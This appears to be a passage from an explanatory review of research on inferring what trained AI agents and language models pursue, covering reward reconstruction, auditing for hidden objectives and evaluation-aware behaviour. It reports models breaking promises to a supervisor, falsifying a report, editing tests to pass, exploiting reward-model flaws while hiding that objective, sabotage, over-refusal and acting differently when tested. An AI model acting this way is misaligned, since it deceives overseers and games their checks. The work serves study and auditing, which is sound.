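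The researchers also tried methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. If the agent starts ignoring the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner produce high regret and become more common in training. In the corner task, all the versions they tested worked when separating levels made up only 1% of the original mix. The strongest version, which was given the best possible return for each level, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

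A version that had to estimate the best return from experience did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. Agents rarely achieve a high return by chance in that task, so the method underestimates the best possible return. All these methods also assume that the designers can supply the correct reward in the unusual levels.

Levels that separate the two goals may be too rare to correct the agent but still common enough for an observer to notice the problem. If 1% of the levels in a log of 10,000 separate the goals, the observer has about 100 levels to check. An agent that goes to the corner in nearly all of them is clearly not pursuing the cheese, even though its average return is at most 0.01 below the best.

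### The effect of earlier training

Many AI systems go through several stages of training with different rewards, so the most recent reward may be a poor guide to what they pursue. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 100 training sequences. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second target. After training, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair.

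Training did not determine which object an agent should choose from a new pair, but most choices were consistent with one another. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object, assuming the softmax choice rule. In 89.73% of the pairs they had not used for fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A reward function with one number per object is therefore a good summary of what these agents did outside training.

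The scores reflected the whole training history. Features of the first target kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more valuable. The second target's new feature then gained less value than it otherwise would have. Changing the order of the targets could change the final preferences.

Brown and Young built a model with ten hidden variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A version that used only the last training stage predicted worse. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

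Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. Even for similar networks in similar mazes, it is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence and used the same type of network throughout, so their pattern may not hold for other training runs or types of network.

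### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

An agent might also learn to pursue the training reward itself. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not, though people often describe reinforcement learning agents as trying to maximise reward. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* examines his claim.

During training, a reward adjusts the network so that the actions that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. The network does not need to represent the reward for this to happen. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Because the robot has never earned a reward by pressing the button itself, its training has given it no tendency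 to do so, even if it later learns what the button does.

Selecting policies for high reward does not guarantee that they will seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the target is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet they mostly pursue things that used to go with it, such as food and love.

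*when is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about what "target" means. A learning algorithm can search for policies that earn high reward even if those policies don't pursue reward themselves. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* similarly distinguishes the metric that training uses to judge behaviour from the states that an agent acts to reach. If learning stops when the agent is released, the metric no longer changes the agent, but the agent still acts to reach its target states.

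The remaining disagreement is empirical, and language models make it more pressing. Unlike the robot, they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about what its grader will reward and gets a high score as a result, training strengthens that reasoning. Predicting the grader is useful on almost every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one.

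*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures drive this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, lists it among its papers for December 2026.

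Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would each lead an AI to do as well as possible in training, and finds no special reason to expect it over the others. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code. It describes this behaviour as increasingly like that of an AI with such a motivation, but still somewhat incoherent.

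### Giving two copies opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether language models learn to pursue their grader's approval. They use "grader" to mean the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training, as well as evaluators and monitors outside it. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They expected reinforcement learning to increase this dependence.

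Ordinary behaviour cannot test the hypothesis, because a model that follows the grader acts the same way as one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. More varied training helped the coin agent but may not help here. The grader still assigns the reward in any situation the developers add, so a model that predicts the reward correctly is never penalised.

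A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of whether it seeks reward. One study examined two checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Testing a model by stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because the model may recognise the test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

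Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, about a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behave, so neither copy had examples to imitate.

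The method needs two authorities with opposed preferences because a model that learns only one authority's preference may assume the other shares it. If the model learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials that described only one authority's preference.

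They measure the difference between the copies in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often one copy shows the behaviour when it believes the grader wants the behaviour and the other authority does not, and p₂ is how often the other copy shows it.

The softmax choice rule offers one way to interpret the gap. Suppose pleasing the grader is worth g to the model, pleasing the other authority is worth d, and the behaviour has its own appeal, a. The behaviour's advantage over the alternative is then a + g − d in one copy and a − g + d in the other. The a terms cancel, so the gap is 2β(g − d). A gap of zero means that the model values pleasing the two authorities equally, and possibly not at all.

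To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gap usually identified the authority each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least reliably of the three.

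The first tests on o3 used coding choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

They then tested honesty. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column uses the formula above.

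| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before the researchers changed its beliefs. Most of the difference therefore comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also produced a small difference early in training and a large one late.

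Redwood Research's test-editing models gave further support. When choosing between two ways of building a list in code, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to edit tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Later checkpoints might simply absorb the documents better, although the researchers found neither this nor the other explanations they examined sufficient. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Even a large gap does not show that approval is the model's final aim, since a model might seek approval to avoid being modified.

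This experiment retrains copies of the model and measures them. The retraining is meant to change only their beliefs about the authorities. An observer who has only a behaviour record can't do this. A log of the late checkpoint's original behaviour would show that it often broke its promise to finish the task, which fits a model that values finished tasks just as well as one that values its grader's approval.

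## Recovering known training rewards from language models' outputs

Researchers can check an inferred reward most easily when they trained the agent themselves and can compare that reward with the one they used. Several groups have done this with language models. An observer who treats a whole reply as one action also does not need to estimate dynamics or a discount factor.

### The reward as a log-ratio

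In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to the one they started from. For each prompt, training then looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(π(reply) / π_before(reply))

Both averages are over replies drawn from π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if π matches the starting model and grows as π moves away from it. The penalty has weight β, so a larger β makes the reward change the model less. The consistency parameter in the softmax choice rule corresponds to 1/β.

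The best π follows in four steps:

1. Multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(R/β), and call the sum of the results Z. Dividing each result by Z gives a new set of probabilities, π*.
2. The quantity to maximise equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*.
3. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π = π*. Training that fully succeeds therefore gives π_after(reply) = π_before(reply) × exp(R(reply)/β) / Z.
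4. Taking logarithms gives R(reply) = β ln(π_after(reply) / π_before(reply)) + β ln Z.

The reward is therefore the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, multiplied by β, plus a constant for each prompt. In this invented example, β = 1 and the model has three possible replies:

| Reply | Reward | Before training | After training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0 | 80% | 51% | −0.46 |
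| Curt | 1 | 15% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Polite | 2 | 5% | 23% | 1.54 |

Adding 0.46 to each log-ratio gives the rewards exactly. An observer who saw only the trained model and applied the softmax choice rule would rank the replies in the opposite order, because the model's probabilities still mostly reflect those it had before training.

The constant differs from prompt to prompt, so the observer can't tell whether a polite reply to one prompt received a higher reward than a polite reply to another. This is the usual ambiguity, in which one number per state can't be determined, with each prompt as a state. An observer who doesn't know β also can't determine the scale of the rewards.

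A similar formula holds for single tokens. *Beyond Imitation* splits the log-probability of each token into a reward and a change in the value of the text so far. When the log-probabilities are added up over a whole reply, the values of the partial texts cancel, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. If training stops early or has side effects, the log-ratio reflects this, and the observer recovers a reward under which the final model would be optimal instead of the reward the developers used.

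To calculate the log-ratio directly, the observer needs the probability of each reply under both the starting model and the trained one. Without these probabilities, samples from both models on the same prompts can be enough. Both methods require the starting model, but a company may release only the trained version, and a log of that version's conversations contains no replies from the starting model.

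### Three reconstructions

Joselowitz and colleagues made an early attempt with two Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used a toxicity classifier as the training reward, then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the starting model and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher by a clear margin. Their candidate reward was a weighted sum of the starting model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

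The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic, and the one inferred from the larger model classified 89% correctly. Both slightly outperformed the classifier that had supplied the training reward. The test therefore measured how well the inferred rewards detect toxicity, whereas a faithful reconstruction would also copy the classifier's mistakes. The researchers had also chosen the pairs by toxicity, so the method did not have to discover what the training reward measured.

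Bou and colleagues studied seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, again with a toxicity classifier as the training reward. For each prompt, they used whatever continuations the model wrote before and after training, each about 20 tokens long. They too modelled the reward as a weighted sum of a language model's internal features. They gave each weight a normal distribution centred on zero and updated it with the two-option softmax formula.

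The average inferred reward ranked the trained model's continuation higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even the true reward would not score 100% on this test, because the starting model sometimes writes the less toxic continuation by chance. In a second task, where the training reward was a model of helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both models.

Beigi and colleagues based their method, IR³, on the log-ratio. They show a network one reply from the trained model and four from the starting model, all to the same prompt, and train it to pick out the trained model's reply. The odds that a reply came from the trained model are proportional to π_after/π_before, and therefore to exp(R/β). Z is the same for all five replies, so it cancels. This lets the network learn the reward without seeing any probabilities. In the example above, if one model's reply is polite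 and the other's is rude, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, that the polite reply came from the trained model.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models:

| Training reward | Rank correlation with the inferred reward | Linear correlation | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% |
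| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% |

The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but only Ultra-RM reaches that figure on both measures. The results are still good, and comparing the inferred reward with the one used in training is a more direct test than using toxicity labels. Rank correlation also depended on the amount of data, rising from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of replies to 0.89 with 50,000.

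### Looking inside the reconstruction

Beigi and colleagues' reward function is a neural network, so it is hard to interpret. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward, so a reader can see why a reply scored well.

They applied this to two bad habits. For a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 suspicious features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious model, they found 19, mostly related to refusals, hedging and stock safety phrases. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of a bad habit to find these features, so researchers can't use it to look for habits that nobody has noticed.

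The features in this analysis come from a network that the observer trained on the agent's outputs, and the network uses them to tell the two models' replies apart. The analysis does not examine the agent's internals, and the agent may represent the same replies quite differently. For example, a "caveats" feature would be evidence that training made caveats more common, but not that the agent has a goal of adding them.

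The other two methods are closer to inspecting a model's internals, because they take their features from a language model's hidden states. They use these features to describe text, so an outsider could try getting them from a public model instead. The inferred reward might then be less accurate, since it can only use distinctions that the public model's features capture.

### What a narrowing distribution shows

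Bou and colleagues argue that their method removes much of the ambiguity about the reward. They process the data in five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. To measure the remaining uncertainty, they sum the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, this sum fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while the accuracy on pairs hardly changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%.

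The fall looks large because the model has many features. If it has one feature for each of the 2,048 dimensions of its hidden states, the typical variance fell by only 29%.

The distribution would also narrow if the inferred reward were wrong. Under the two-option softmax formula, how much certainty a pair adds depends on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one continuation beats the other, and not on which continuation came from the trained model. If someone labelled the pairs at random, p would stay near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. The distribution would then narrow at least as fast as with the correct labels, and the observer would become confident that every weight is close to zero.

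Splitting the data into rounds should not help by itself, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrives in one batch or five. The extra narrowing comes from the approximation if the single round used all the data, and from having more data if the single round used only a fifth of it.

The approximation is also least accurate where the ambiguity is greatest, because it treats the weights as independent. As in the maze regression, when features overlap, a higher weight on one can offset a lower weight on another. Suppose two features are always equal, each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the data measure the sum of the weights with an error variance of 0.01. Each weight still has a variance of about 0.5, but the approximation would give about 0.01.

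A narrow distribution therefore shows only that the data has determined the weights on a fixed list of features, and with this approximation it may not show that. If the training reward depends on something the features leave out, more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the features and that using a weighted sum is restrictive.

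The uncertainty estimates are more useful for spotting unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the altered cases from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Using the output's toxicity score instead gave only 0.55 to 0.58. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data, but this is close to a mathematical necessity, because the variance of a weighted sum with independent weights is itself a kind of squared distance.

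### What retraining shows

All three groups also trained a language model on the inferred reward to see whether it would behave like the original trained model. Joselowitz and colleagues measured how often their models produced toxic text:

| Model | Starting model | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

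The result for the smaller model is encouraging. For the larger one, the true reward had barely reduced toxicity, so there was little reduction for the inferred reward to reproduce.

Retraining a model with the recovered reward can reveal errors that comparing pairs of outputs misses. When Bou and colleagues trained a new model with the reward from their first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Neither original model wrote much text like this, so the pairs contained little evidence about how to score it. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

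Success is harder to interpret. Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of recreating the trained model from the starting one:

| Model | KL divergence from the trained model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 |
| Trained to imitate the trained model's replies | 0.044 | 3.78 |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 |
| Trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.018 | 4.52 |
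| The trained model itself | 0 | 4.55 |

The inferred reward recovered 94% of the improvement in true reward but closed only about half of the distance to the trained model, so a model can earn nearly the same reward while giving noticeably different replies. DPO did better on both measures, even though it builds no separate reward network and instead adjusts the model directly to favour the trained model's replies over the starting model's. Recreating the behaviour is therefore not strong evidence that an observer has found the reward behind it.

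Bou and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues both retrained the same starting model, with a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty keeps the new model's replies close to those the observer used to infer the reward, where the inferred reward is most likely to be right. Training a different starting model or using a new type of prompt would test the inferred reward harder.

Researchers can also test an inferred reward by changing it and observing the effect. When Beigi and colleagues subtracted the suspicious features from the reward and trained the overcautious model further, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. At least some of those features were evidently related to its overcaution.

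### Trade-offs between honesty and kindness

The features in these studies come from neural networks and have no obvious meaning. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* instead starts with three values that psychologists have used to explain polite speech in humans. In each test, someone who has made something, such as a cake, asks a speaker for an opinion of it. The language model is told how many stars out of five the speaker thinks it deserves, and picks one of eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not terrible".

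The probability of each description follows a softmax rule:

P(description) ∝ exp(α (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × image))

Information measures how well a listener could work out the true rating, and kindness is the rating that the listener would infer. Image measures how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This balance, φ, ranges from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The researchers infer φ, α and the weights from how often the model chooses each description.

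The researchers applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not, so they projected more honesty. When the researchers told the models to make the listener feel good, φ fell sharply and the weight on image rose. They suggest this combination is a sign of sycophancy.

The inferred values predicted choices in held-out tests with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values. Random values are a weak baseline, since a simple table of how often each model picked each description might also have beaten them.

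The researchers also followed Qwen and Llama models through preference training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model mattered more than the feedback data or training method. This is consistent with the log-ratio derivation, in which a trained model's replies reflect both its reward and the starting model's tendencies. The method fits only the trained model's choices, so it cannot separate the two.

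The method is practical because it needs only ordinary access to a model and its results are easy to read. But someone has to list the values in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that the three used here (information, kindness and image) may not be the best description of language models. A model with a secret loyalty to one country would still get scores only for those three values.

### Objectives that nobody told the observer about

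Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which the observers had no such list. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it.

The first group invented 52 flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught a language model about all 52 flaws but trained it to exploit only some of them. The model began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this.

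After investigating freely, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour. They had to explain the cause and list other behaviours that came from the same cause. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports what access the teams had:

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and a sample of its training data | All found the objective |
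| One | Only the ability to query the model | Did not find it |

The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. On the fastest team, one researcher using a sparse autoencoder on the model took 90 minutes. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour worked just as well.

This was a single game with four teams, and the unsuccessful team had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data. Anthropic considers the data crucial but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. A real model's training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything.

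The methods described earlier would have had trouble with this model. Comparing its outputs before and after training could reveal a reward for chocolate in recipes, and perhaps for many of the other 51 behaviours. But these behaviours are linked only by the model's belief that reward models score them highly. To propose the right candidate reward, an observer would need that belief as a feature, and it does not appear in the text of any reply.

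Later audits used AI agents as investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with access to the model's internals and training data solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse elsewhere.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test without training data. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

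| What the agent could do besides chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Write the openings of many replies and have the model continue them | 51.6% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals, but they need more control over its input than most chat services allow. They also rely on a second language model to generate varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chatting with the model.

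The second of these tools was especially good at finding a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An ordinary conversation was unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because the model behaved normally with everyone else. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated such users.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

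Audits are easier when the model does not hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an AI agent five models to examine. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones.

### Agents that respond to being tested

A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behaviour in a finite set of tests can't identify such a model's objective under three assumptions:

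1. The observer sees the agent in only a limited set of situations.
2. The agent's behaviour can depend on a signal that is more common in tests than in ordinary use.
3. The possible objectives include two that lead to the same behaviour throughout the tests but different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of a test record depends on what the tester does, which signals the agent receives and how the agent responds to them. The first two are the same under both objectives, and by the third assumption the agent's responses are too. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both, so no analysis of the records can distinguish the two objectives.

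The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which can hold even for agents that know nothing about tests. For example, an observer could not tell from the coin agent's training levels whether its goal was "reach the coin" or "reach the end". The second assumption makes the problem harder to solve. An observer can usually add more varied situations, but if each new test also carries the signal, the agent will behave well in all of them. A model that acts on what it believes a grader wants, as the later o3 checkpoint did, could have a reason to respond to such a signal.

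Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe path. In ordinary use, they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. The simulation ran each agent 100,000 times under both conditions:

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in ordinary use |
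|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The 100,000 test runs did not distinguish the agents, but five runs in ordinary use would have a 96% chance of exposing the second. An observer whose log included such runs could add the guardrails to the state and discover what that agent was responding to.

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that the theorem holds universally or that it contradicts inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Results about which rewards an observer can identify normally assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is collecting data. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives related limits for models that respond to hidden features of their context. Its bounds describe worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models respond to such features.

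Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change between tests and ordinary use:

largest difference in any action's probability ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the amount of information, in nats, that the agent's input gives about whether it is in a test, assuming tests and ordinary use are equally likely. If I is 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. If I is 0.5 or more, the formula sets no limit on the difference. An observer can therefore make tests more informative by making them harder to distinguish from ordinary use. A log of ordinary use avoids the problem, unless the agent can tell when someone is recording it.
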